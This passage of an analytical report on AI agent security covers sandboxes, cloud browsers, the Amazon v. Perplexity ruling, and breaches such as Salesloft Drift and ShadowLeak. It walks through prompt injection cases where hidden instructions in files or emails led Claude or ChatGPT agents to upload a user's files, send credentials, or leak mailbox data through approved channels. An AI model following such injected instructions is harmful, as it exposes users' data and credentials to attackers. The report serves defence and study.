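For the invoice errand, the user could share a read-only folder of purchase records. Instructions hidden in the invoice could then make the agent read the other purchase records, but they couldn't make its commands open the tax returns. This protection covers only files. Once the user adds a mail connector, the agent can reach the mailbox, and the virtual machine doesn't limit what it does there.

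### Why the agent loop left the virtual machine

In the first version of Cowork, the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine along with the commands, so no program outside the virtual machine could exempt a command from it. This was a security advantage over Claude Code, where a program outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can let a command run outside it.

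But when the virtual machine failed to start, the loop failed too, and Cowork couldn't help the user find out what was wrong. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the host and left the commands in the virtual machine. It also moved local plug-ins out, because inside the virtual machine they were hard to audit, tended to break when it updated, and couldn't work with databases on the user's computer.

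The virtual machine still confines any code the agent runs, so Anthropic argues that the loop's move had minimal effect on security. But the loop also reads and writes files in the shared folders and fetches web pages, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*. Since the move, only permission checks in Anthropic's own application limit these actions. A mistake in those checks could expose any file on the user's account, whereas in the first version files outside the shared folders were not available to the loop.

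Such mistakes are common. For example, Anthropic warns against checking a file's path before working out whether the file is a shortcut to somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues found similar flaws in OpenClaw.

After the move, the two products look more alike than their descriptions suggest:

| | Claude Code with its sandbox on | Cowork on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop and file tools | Outside the sandbox | Outside the virtual machine |
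| Shell commands | Inside the sandbox | Inside the virtual machine |
| Files that commands can read | Almost the whole computer, unless the user blocks them | Shared folders and Claude's settings folder |
| Credentials | Readable by commands unless the user blocks or masks them | In the host's keychain, with a session token in the virtual machine |
| If the boundary can't start | Commands run without it, by default | Commands stop, while file and web tools keep working |

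The last row shows an important difference. A Cowork user loses some functions if the virtual machine breaks, while a Claude Code user whose sandbox breaks may keep working without its protection.

Most new Cowork sessions no longer use the local virtual machine. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes cloud sessions as the default, with local sessions kept only for existing desktop installations. In *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*, Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic employee explaining that users disliked the virtual machine's effect on disk space, battery and speed, and that work stopped when they closed the laptop.

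### Project settings that ran before the user agreed

When a developer opens an unfamiliar project in Claude Code, the program asks whether they trust the folder. This matters because developers often download a stranger's project just to review it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before the user had answered. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings file during startup, and any hook in that file ran immediately.

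The mistake was treating a settings file as passive data, safe to read before anyone has decided whether to trust its author. Turning on the sandbox wouldn't have helped, because hooks run outside it.

The security company Check Point found flaws of this kind and showed that they also put credentials at risk. One project setting could redirect Claude Code's traffic, including the developer's Anthropic API key, to an attacker's server. Keys in the same workspace share access to its stored files, so one stolen key could expose a whole team's work.

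Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait until the user has accepted the trust prompt before it reads or acts on a project's settings. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), a public vulnerability record, lists version 1.0.111 as the fix for one of the flaws. Check Point confirms that all the flaws it reported were fixed before it published them in February 2026.

This fully fixes the order of events, but it doesn't help a developer who accepts the prompt without looking at the project, as many people do when a question interrupts their work.

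### The employee who pasted an attacker's prompt

In February 2026, Anthropic tested its staff by having a researcher email an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The email looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, and the prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one instruction was to send the employee's Amazon Web Services credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic then repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of the runs.

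The 24 out of 25 figure measures only how reliably this one prompt worked once somebody had pasted it. The account describes just one employee who fell for such an email, so we can't tell from it how often that happens.

Anthropic had assumed that users want whatever they type. Its defences in the model detect actions that depart from the user's request, such as those prompted by an instruction in a web page. In this case, the harmful action was part of the request. Anthropic says that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. That seems generous to the model, because a careful contractor might have asked why setting up a project involved sending passwords to a stranger, but a defence can't depend on the agent asking.

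Anthropic concludes that only the environment can stop this attack, by keeping the credential file out of the agent's reach and blocking the transfer no matter who asked for it. Claude Code offers both protections, but neither is on by default. The sandbox is off, and turning it on does not by itself make credential files unreadable.

With the sandbox on, sending data to an unfamiliar address would at least trigger a check. In manual mode, however, the approval request goes to the employee who has just pasted the prompt and presumably expects it to do something. A company can avoid these requests with an Anthropic setting that limits sandboxed commands to a fixed list of domains, which staff can't extend. Claude Code then blocks any other address without asking for approval.

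After the exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive text string to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Files that left through an approved address

Cowork's virtual machine could contact only approved addresses. These had to include Anthropic's API, which programs use to reach its models, because Cowork can't work without it. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, credits the company PromptArmor with finding a way around the restriction in January 2026.

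The attack began with a malicious file in the user's shared folder. It contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list. Anthropic said the sandbox had "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

It was wrong to assume that an approved address is safe to send data to, because one server may do many things for many customers. Anthropic's API handles model requests and stores files for anyone with a valid key. So when Anthropic allowed the address for model requests, it also allowed the agent to upload files to any account whose key it had.

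Anthropic now thinks of each entry on such a list as a "capability grant". Adding a domain gives the agent every function it can reach there, including ones nobody considered when approving the domain.

Keeping the user's credentials out of the virtual machine didn't prevent this leak, because the attacker had supplied their own. To stop it, a rule would have had to check whose account a request used as well as where it was going.

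Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine. It inspects traffic to the API and passes on only requests that carry the session's own token, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's server fetch data from elsewhere. The proxy has to be in the virtual machine because Anthropic cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program once they reach its servers.

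The fix works for this address because Anthropic knows which token a Cowork session should use. Other addresses on a company's list don't get this protection automatically.

Anthropic concluded more broadly that standard components such as hypervisors had held up, while its own code around them had failed. Two months later, The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* reported that researchers had escaped Cowork's virtual machine and reached files across a Mac, partly through a flaw in a standard component. According to the article, Anthropic had closed the researchers' report without a direct fix.

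### What an address list can and can't control

An agent that pays invoices would need at least two addresses on its list, one for the mail service and one for the supplier's site. Each grants more than the errand requires:

| Allowed address | What the errand needs | What else the agent could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Mail service | Read one invoice | Forward the mailbox to anyone |
| Supplier's site | Pay one invoice | Place new orders, change the delivery address |

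A narrower rule would allow only requests that read a message or pay an invoice, and only from the user's own accounts. To enforce it, a proxy would have to decrypt each request and recognise what it does. Someone would also have to write rules for each site and update them when the site changed. Java's maintainers found that few developers would write detailed permissions even for their own programs.

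By default, Claude Code's proxy checks only the host name that a program asks for and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can therefore let data out, since an attacker can have an account there too. A program may also be able to name a permitted host and then reach a different one behind it. An organisation can substitute its own proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but that proxy can then read every password and private file that passes through it.

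The machine that a host name refers to can also change, as it did for the Java applets. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever machine an allowed host name referred to, even if that was the user's own computer. The proxy now looks up the name first and refuses to connect if the name resolves only to local addresses. It can't make this check for traffic it forwards through a company's proxy, because that proxy does the lookup.

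Finally, the list restricts only the agent's shell commands. Claude Code's built-in tool for fetching web pages follows separate permission rules, and a plug-in on the user's machine can contact any address the user can. A user who has restricted the sandbox to the supplier's site might reasonably but mistakenly think they have restricted the whole agent.

Even so, a short list is worth having. It would have stopped the phished employee's credentials from going to an unknown server, and it limits an attacker to the functions of a few known services.

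### Security software that couldn't see inside

Many companies install endpoint detection software on employees' computers, which monitors programs and files for signs of an attack. When these companies evaluated Cowork, they asked why the software couldn't detect what the agent was doing. From the host, the virtual machine looked like a single program, and the software couldn't inspect anything inside it.

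Isolating the agent hid it from the people responsible for noticing problems, although isolation had been assumed only to make the computer safer. Anthropic could offer only a partial fix, letting administrators export records of Cowork's activity. They can read these only afterwards, and the records contain only what Cowork was designed to report.

In June 2026, Anthropic still told administrators that Cowork's activity didn't appear in its audit logs or in the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of their employees' use. By October, according to Anthropic, the Compliance API included it. Endpoint software still can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine or in cloud sessions. Moving the loop onto the host probably made some of the agent's work on local files visible to that software again, although Anthropic moved it for other reasons.

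Better logs wouldn't necessarily expose a hijacked agent. Anthropic points out that when an injection leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. It therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, even though this adds delay and misses some attacks. If an invoice with false bank details got past that check, the log would show a payment by the user's own agent from the user's own account.

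## Cloud browsers that store the user's logins, and Amazon v. Perplexity

Cowork's cloud sessions keep working after the user closes the laptop, but an agent that pays invoices also needs a browser signed in to the supplier's site. The agent loses access to a browser on the laptop whenever the laptop is off, while running the browser on the provider's machines means the user's login has to be there too.

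### Where six products keep the browser and the login

Microsoft's Edge and Perplexity's Comet run the browser on the user's device. *Where Does an Agent's Browser Live* quotes Microsoft's statement in its documentation that all of the agent's actions run locally. In the business version, Microsoft blocks the agent's access to passwords and payment methods, so the agent has to stop and ask the user when a task needs them.

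The appeal court's opinion in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), describes how Comet works. Its agent, called the Assistant, takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

A Cowork session runs in the cloud, but according to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, the browser is part of the desktop app. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* explains that if the user closes the app, the session continues but can't reach anything on the computer.

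The other three products run the browser in the cloud. They are ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks; Devin, Cognition's coding agent; and Grok Bot, xAI's personal agent. The table shows the arrangements as of November 2026, except for the Edge row, which is from August.

| Product | Where the browser runs | Where the login is kept | What the model can see | Who shares the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
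| Edge | User's device | User's device | Web pages, but not passwords or payment details in the business version | The user and the agent |
| Comet | User's device | User's device | Screenshots of pages | The user and the agent |
| Cowork | Desktop app on the user's device | User's device | Pages in its own browser, including any site the user has signed in to there | Later Cowork sessions on that computer |
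| ChatGPT Work | OpenAI's cloud | OpenAI's cloud, as cookies | Signed-in pages, but not the password | The user's later tasks |
| Devin | Cognition's cloud | Saved browser profile, plus a store for secrets | Signed-in pages; Devin can also log in with passwords saved for it | Anyone in the organisation |
| Grok Bot | One cloud computer per user | That computer, plus a store called Vault | Signed-in pages, but not passwords | All of the user's Bots |

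Cowork's browser starts without any logins. The user can sign in to sites one by one or import cookies from their everyday browser. In August 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks* reported that the import excluded banking, email and single-sign-on sites by default. By late November, Anthropic had changed the import to select every site by default, so the user has to deselect any they don't want to include. The import list labels banking, email and sign-in providers and shows them first.

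Someone who accepts the list without changing it therefore gives the agent every login on it. A sign-in provider's cookie may be the riskiest, since it can give the agent access to other sites where the user logs in through that provider. Anthropic blocks some high-risk sites and has Claude ask before acting on any site for the first time. But it strongly advises against using the browser for financial accounts, which is hard to reconcile with selecting their logins by default.

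### How a secure sign-in form works

At launch, ChatGPT's cloud browser worked only on public pages and accepted no passwords. OpenAI has since added a sign-in form, which OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes as follows:

1. The agent reaches a sign-in page and pauses.
2. A separate review model checks the request, and the page that will receive the password, for signs of phishing.
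3. The user sees the site's address and a preview of the form, and can inspect the live page.
4. The user enters the username, the password and any one-time code.
5. The username and password go directly to the cloud browser. The model doesn't see them, and ChatGPT doesn't store them.
6. The site logs the browser in, and the agent resumes the task.

If the user typed the password into the chat instead, the agent loop would send it to the model again in every later round. The form keeps the password from the model, so an injected instruction can't make the model repeat it.

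The form doesn't protect the password if the page is fake. A prompt injection in the invoice email could send the agent to a copy of the supplier's site, and the form would then send the password to the attacker. The phishing check and the user's own check of the address are meant to prevent this. The user also has to trust OpenAI's machine, because the browser that receives the password runs on it.

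Grok Bot can often log in without the user. According to xAI's *Use the computer and apps*, it first tries a login saved in Vault, then a password manager such as 1Password, and only then shows the user a form. It can also fetch a one-time code sent by email if the user has linked their Gmail or Outlook mailbox. With the supplier's password in Vault and the mailbox linked, the agent can therefore complete both steps of the login, which is convenient but means the second factor no longer requires a person.

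xAI's pages disagree about payment cards. xAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ* states that Vault fills in saved cards without the model seeing them. But xAI also tells users that, in chats in the Grok Bot app, a Bot can see a saved card's number and security code so that it can type them at checkout. Users should assume that the Bot can see them.

### The session cookie left behind

After the user logs in, the site's session cookie stays in the cloud browser. OpenAI keeps the session for future tasks until it expires or the user clears it. Notebookcheck points out that the cookie alone is enough to open the account.

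Cognition says Devin's saved browser profiles contain "session state, not credentials", because they exclude Chrome's saved passwords. But the profiles include cookies and session tokens, which prove the user's identity to a website just as a password does. A stolen cookie is still usually less dangerous than a stolen password. It eventually expires and, unless it belongs to a sign-in provider, usually opens only one service, while a stolen password may also work on other sites where the user reused it. Many sites also require the current password to set a new one, so a cookie alone isn't enough to change it.

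An attacker can misuse the cookie without copying it, by hijacking the agent and having it place an order. The sign-in form can't prevent this, because the user is already logged in.

Clearing a site's data in ChatGPT's settings signs the cloud browser out of that site. But if someone has already copied the cookie, deleting the original may not disable the copy, so the user should also end the session on the website itself. Many sites have an option to sign out of all devices.

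### What the user gains

With a cloud browser, someone could start the invoice errand from a phone and then turn off all their devices. The agent would continue until it needed information, a sign-in or a confirmation. OpenAI has ChatGPT ask for confirmation before a payment, so the user would still have to respond at least once.

The cloud browser also can't use the laptop's browser tabs, saved passwords or existing logins, which limits what an injection can reach. But the purchase record is on the laptop, so the user would have to upload it and leave a copy with the provider. Cowork can open the file on the laptop while the desktop app is connected, but the agent still sends what it reads to the cloud.

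Grok Bot can also start work by itself. A user can give it an email address and set up a routine that runs whenever a supplier emails that address. By default, the routine accepts only mail that passes standard sender checks. These stop most forged addresses, but not an attacker who has taken over the supplier's real mailbox. xAI writes that a Bot treats other people's email as information, not instructions, but models don't always do this.

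Several Bots can use the browser at the same time, each on its own screen. A company could divide thirty invoices among them and finish sooner, but the confirmation requests would also arrive closer together, which makes it more tempting to approve them without reading them.

Some websites block visitors from data centres. OpenAI warns that a site that works normally in the user's own browser may block the cloud browser. xAI lets Grok Bot users get around this by routing the cloud computer's web traffic through their desktop, so that it reaches websites from the desktop's IP address.

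### One computer shared by several agents

All of a user's Grok Bots work on the same cloud computer. They share its browser cookies, files and command-line credentials, so one Bot can continue what another started. xAI warns users not to treat separate Bots as a security boundary. Their separate screens only keep them from interfering with each other's work.

Suppose a user has three Bots, one for newsletters, one for invoices and one for travel, and each needs two logins. A prompt injection in a newsletter can reach all six logins on the shared computer, but could reach only two if each Bot had its own computer. Each login is also exposed to more attacks, because hostile text read by any of the three Bots can lead to it. Adding a Bot therefore increases the number of logins that an injection in an existing Bot can reach, even if the new Bot's job is harmless.

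The effects can also last, because a hijacked Bot could leave a file with hidden instructions for another Bot to read later. If one Bot starts a plug-in with a command, the other Bots can use it too. Resetting the computer may not remove the problem, because xAI's reset function restores saved files and logins.

xAI does reduce some of these risks. It keeps the access tokens for connected apps on a separate server, so a Bot can use Gmail without being able to copy the token, although every Bot can still use the mailbox. A second model, Auto Review, can block an action or require approval. Each user's computer is a virtual machine of its own, so one customer's Bots shouldn't be able to reach another's. But by default the computer can contact any address on the internet, and only enterprise customers can restrict it to a list of approved ones. To give one Bot separate credentials, xAI advises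 creating a separate user account for it.

Devin's saved profiles are shared more widely, because anyone in the organisation can start a session with the logins they contain. Cognition therefore recommends using a dedicated service account rather than a personal one. A finance team could reasonably share its login for the supplier's website, but an employee who saved their own mailbox login would give every colleague who uses Devin access to their email.

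*Where Does an Agent's Browser Live* ranks local browsers as the most secure because the logins never leave the user's machine. That is a good reason to prefer them if the worry is a break-in at the provider, but a weaker one if the worry is prompt injection. A cloud browser that holds only the supplier's login exposes less to an injection than Comet does when it is logged in to all of the user's everyday accounts.

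### Amazon's claim against Perplexity

Where the browser runs can also affect who is legally responsible for what an agent does. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's shop, and it repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to have Comet identify itself to websites when its agent was active. Identifying itself would have let Amazon block it.

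In November 2025, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to show that Perplexity:

1. intentionally accessed a computer
2. did so without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do
3. obtained information in this way
4. obtained it from a "protected" computer, which includes those used in interstate commerce
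5. caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Amazon relied on a 2016 decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power ran a service that worked through its users' Facebook accounts with their permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could revoke Power's access anyway. Power broke the law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop.

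In March 2026, a district court in California considered the case close but granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a lawsuit continues. It found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The order never took effect, because the district court delayed it for a week and the Ninth Circuit then suspended the order until it could hear Perplexity's appeal.

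### The Ninth Circuit's decision

On 4 August 2026, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. The panel decided that Amazon was unlikely to prove the first of the five points, that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. It did not rule on the other four.

Perplexity argued that access means gaining entry to a computer system, and that none of its computers had ever contacted Amazon's. Amazon's pages went to the user's computer, and only screenshots went on to Perplexity. Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't navigate a shop by itself, and that Perplexity's servers directed everything the Assistant did.

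The court first accepted that Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. It then decided that the Assistant itself could not be the one accessing Amazon, because the law applies to people and companies and the Assistant is a tool. Finally, it concluded that the user was entering Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity did not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

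Two other reasons supported this reading. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve its ambiguities in the defendant's favor. Amazon's interpretation might also have made ordinary customers guilty of helping Perplexity break in. The court distinguished *Power Ventures* partly because the judges in that case had assumed, without discussing the point, that Power accessed Facebook's computers.

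The judges also found Amazon's evidence of security risks weak. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. The finding doesn't show that Comet is safe against prompt injection.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court, where the August ruling sent it.

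### Would the ruling protect a cloud browser?

The first step of the court's reasoning depended on the requests coming from the user's device, but that fact didn't decide the case alone. After accepting that Perplexity's servers had no direct contact with Amazon's, the court wrote that it "must nevertheless" consider access through the Assistant. Smith expressly leaves open whether Perplexity might, on different facts, control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself gains entry. A company therefore can't assume that running the browser on the user's device will always protect it. The court also didn't rule that a provider is liable when its own machines contact a website, since the case didn't involve such a product.

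Any implications for ChatGPT Work, Devin or Grok Bot are inferences from the decision. Their browsers run on the providers' machines, which normally contact the shop directly, so the first step of Perplexity's defence would fail. The law firm Wilson Sonsini draws a similar lesson and advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents use. But a provider could still argue that its agent is only a tool and that the user is the one accessing the site.

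Older cases support both sides. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, discusses two of them in a comment on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. In a copyright case about Cablevision, which recorded television programmes for customers on its own servers, the court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. That reasoning would help a cloud browser's provider. In a 2007 case, Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy seats. As Goldman understands the facts, RMG also relayed the brokers' requests through its own internet addresses, much as a cloud browser's provider does.

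Products between the two extremes are harder to classify. Cowork's browser runs on the user's device and takes instructions from the cloud, so it most resembles Comet. Grok Bot's browser runs in the cloud, but if the user routes its traffic through their desktop, the shop receives its requests from the user's IP address. A court would have to decide whether the location of the browser, the route of its traffic or control over the agent matters most.

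A ruling that the user is the one accessing a website also leaves the user answerable to the website's owner. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring claims against Perplexity's users. If a supplier forbids agents in its terms, it might close a customer's account even if the agent paid the invoice correctly.

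## Salesloft Drift and ShadowLeak: two failures on hosted services

A provider that stores its users' logins has to protect all of them from theft and stop its own agent from giving the users' data away. In 2025, thieves stole access tokens from Drift, a chat product owned by the sales software company Salesloft, and used them to copy data from other companies' accounts. The same year, ChatGPT was found to have a flaw, which its discoverers named ShadowLeak, that meant a single email could make it send out data from a user's mailbox.

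### Why a chat product held customers' tokens

Drift put a chat window on a company's website. Cloudflare (2025), which runs a network that speeds up and protects websites, used Drift to let visitors contact the company. Cloudflare kept its support cases in Salesforce, an online service for customer records. Drift could connect to its customers' Salesforce accounts, presumably to add details from a chat to the right record.

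An administrator logged in to Salesforce once and approved the connection through OAuth, a standard way of giving one service access to another without sharing a password. Drift then held an access token and a refresh token, which it could exchange for a new access token when the old one expired. This let the chat window work at night with no employee logged in. A hosted agent that pays invoices while the user sleeps needs a similar arrangement with the mail service.

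### How the thieves got in

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response company, to investigate. In the breach notices on its *Trust Center*, Salesloft says that the intruders had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded code from it. They then entered Drift's systems at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens.

*The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), an analysis by the security company SpecterOps, explains how a break-in at GitHub could lead to one at AWS. Salesloft kept the secrets for deploying its software in GitHub, so anyone who got in there could also get into AWS. In September 2025, the security news site CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into either system, or why it stored the tokens where it did.

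The table combines dates from Salesloft, Cloudflare and *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's investigators (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion begins |
| 8 August | The thieves start using stolen tokens on customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | They use other Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
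| 17 August | They copy the text of Cloudflare's support cases |
| 18 August | Last day on which Google's investigators report use of the Salesforce tokens |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23 August | The two companies notify Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google confirms the theft of the email tokens and announces that it has revoked them |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline, and Mandiant's timeline ends |

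The thieves therefore used the Salesforce tokens for at least eleven days. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though fewer may have lost data.

According to Larsen and colleagues, the thieves mainly wanted more credentials. They searched the stolen records for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases can contain such secrets because customers sometimes paste a key or a log into a request for help. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. The breach also exposed secrets belonging to Cloudflare's customers, many of whom had probably never heard of Drift.

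The thieves stole the tokens that connected Drift, an AI chat agent, to other services. They did not have to deceive a language model, and they could have done the same to a product with no AI in it.

### One store of tokens, hundreds of customers

The breach reached so many organisations because Salesloft held tokens for all of them. SpecterOps writes that customers probably thought of Drift as an approved app inside Salesforce, but in practice they had "extended their trust boundary outward into Salesloft's cloud." If each company had run the chat software on its own server, the thieves would have had to break into each one separately, though some would have been easier targets.

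The customers' device security, such as antivirus software, made no difference because the thieves' traffic never touched a customer's laptop or office network. The thieves connected to Salesforce from rented servers and through Tor, a network that hides a user's address. A second login factor wouldn't have helped either, because the token stood for a login that an administrator had already approved.

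Customers could, however, help protect their Salesforce accounts by accepting connections only from certain IP addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that this restriction blocked an attempt to use a stolen Drift token on Okta's account. It is easier to set up for a hosted service than for an agent on a laptop, because Drift connected from a published list of addresses, while a laptop agent connects from wherever its owner happens to be.

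Few companies had set this up. CyberScoop describes it as slow manual work that needs help from every vendor involved, and Okta says many online services don't offer the setting. It also wouldn't have stopped a thief who sent requests from Drift's own servers, because those requests would have come from a permitted address.

Okta, which sells this feature, also recommends tying each token to the program that requested it. The program must prove with every request that it holds a matching private key, so a copied token is useless by itself. But if the provider stores the key with the token, a thief can take both.

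Narrow permissions limited the damage in one part of the breach. The stolen email tokens opened only the mailboxes connected to Drift, not others at the same company.

### An email that made ChatGPT leak a mailbox

Deep Research is a mode of ChatGPT that finds and reads many sources, then writes a report. It runs on OpenAI's servers, and in 2025 users could connect it to Gmail. On 18 September 2025, the security company Radware (2025) announced that an attacker could use this connection to steal data from a user's mailbox.

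The attack was a prompt injection. The attacker sent the user an email containing instructions that a person wouldn't notice. When the user later gave Deep Research a task involving the mailbox, the agent read the email, followed the instructions and used its ordinary tool for opening web pages to send personal details from other messages to a server the attacker controlled. The flaw was treating that tool as read-only when it can also send data out, as Trail of Bits later showed with browser agents.

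Radware calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email, though they still have to ask the agent for something that leads it to the mailbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* reports that the researchers went through a long period of trial and error to write a working email, but that the final version succeeded every time. The article doesn't give the number of trials, so the 100% success rate mainly shows that the attack was reliable against the mid-2025 version of the agent.

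ShadowLeak was a demonstration by researchers, and neither Radware nor Infosecurity Magazine names a real victim. That is only mildly reassuring, because a victim would have had almost no way to notice the attack.

### Why the customer's network monitoring saw nothing

A company's network monitoring records traffic between its own devices and the internet. In ShadowLeak, Google hosted the mailbox, OpenAI hosted the agent, and the stolen data went directly from OpenAI's servers to the attacker. The only traffic on the company's network was the employee's encrypted conversation with ChatGPT, which looked the same with or without the theft. The agent could have kept working after the employee closed the laptop.

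Earlier attacks on AI assistants were easier to detect. Infosecurity Magazine contrasts ShadowLeak with EchoLeak and AgentFlayer, in which the assistant displayed attacker-controlled content in the user's window. The request carrying the data then came from the user's device, where the company had a chance to block it. Even Cowork's local virtual machine, which security software couldn't inspect, sent its traffic through the user's computer.

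Google's records would presumably have shown ChatGPT reading the mailbox, but the user had authorised this access. Only OpenAI could have seen both the reading and the request that followed.

The victims of the Drift breach were better off in this respect because the thieves took the data from Salesforce, which keeps logs that its customers can examine. Cloudflare used those logs to reconstruct the theft almost to the second, even though the thieves had deleted the job that copied the data.

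### The reply in favour of hosting

One argument for hosting is that a provider can patch the software for every user at once, revoke tokens centrally and keep full logs. Someone who runs an agent at home has to do all of this alone, and many people won't. The two incidents partly support this argument.

Radware reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) dates the patch to early August, and OpenAI told Radware about the patch on 3 September. Users didn't have to install anything, whereas the flaw that let a web page steal OpenClaw's Gateway token remained on each computer until its owner updated OpenClaw.

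But with one central patch, every user has to wait for it. The flaw was open to attack for six or seven weeks after the report, and users who had connected Gmail couldn't fix it themselves. They could have disconnected the mailbox, but nobody had told them there was a reason to. Makers of local software also normally keep a flaw secret until there is a fix. Afterwards, though, an OpenClaw user can look up which versions had the flaw and check whether they ran one. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak silently, according to Infosecurity Magazine, so its users couldn't make that check.

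The patch also didn't end attacks of this kind. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a second flaw that Radware found. An attacker could use ChatGPT's memory as well as its connectors, and so keep access for longer. OpenAI patched this flaw in December 2025.

**Revocation.** Central revocation is the best evidence for hosting in either incident. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every stolen Salesforce token, including those of customers who did not yet know of the breach. Cloudflare, one of those customers, learned of it three days later. Without central revocation, the thieves could have kept using each token until its owner found out.

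The token revocation still came too late to protect Cloudflare's data. The thieves first logged in to the company's Salesforce account on 12 August, spent several days studying it, and copied the support cases in just over three minutes on 17 August.

The revocation also missed some credentials. Salesloft at first told customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce that the breach didn't affect them. Eight days after the revocation, Google confirmed that the thieves had email tokens too. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, and Salesloft could only advise them to cancel those keys. It also couldn't revoke the passwords and keys that the thieves found in the stolen records, because those belonged to other companies' systems.

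**Logs.** Larsen and colleagues confirm that the thieves' deletions didn't affect Salesforce's logs, which helped the victims work out what they had lost. Salesloft's own records did less to protect anyone during the intrusion, which began about five months before the first revocation. Salesloft improved its logging afterwards. In ShadowLeak, the relevant logs were OpenAI's, and the customer couldn't see them. A provider's logs are useful to customers only if the provider reads them or lets customers read them.

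### Similar breaches in 2026

The closest match in 2026 is a breach at Context AI. In June 2025, the company released AI Office Suite, a hosted service whose agents made documents and presentations. Users could also let the agents act in their other accounts, so the service held OAuth tokens for those accounts.

According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), the company stopped an intrusion into its AWS environment in March 2026, hired investigators, notified one customer and shut the product down. It learned only in April that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens. Some of that information came from Vercel, a web hosting company, where the intruder had already used one of the tokens. Shutting down the servers had not disabled the copied tokens.

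A Vercel employee had signed up for Context AI's AI Office Suite with a work account and granted it every permission it requested. Vercel wasn't a Context AI customer, but its settings allowed the employee to do this. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account, and finally reached Vercel customers' environment variables. These settings, which a program reads when it runs, often include keys. The attacker could read only those that customers hadn't marked as sensitive. Vercel says the compromise of Context AI's app may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations.

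As with Drift, a thief stole tokens from a hosted AI product and used them at a company that wasn't the first target. Again, the thief didn't have to deceive a model. But the permissions were much broader this time. Drift's email tokens each opened a single mailbox, while one token from AI Office Suite led to a hosting company's systems.

A series of faster attacks followed in the autumn. The targets weren't all agent services, but they stored the kinds of credentials that agents use:

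| Company | What it does | What the attacker reached |
|---|---|---|
| Railway, October | Hosts applications | Decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000 |
| Trigger.dev, November | Runs background jobs and AI agents | Environment variables of some organisations |
| Airbyte, November | Copies data between services | Some of the credentials that customers had stored in Airbyte Cloud |

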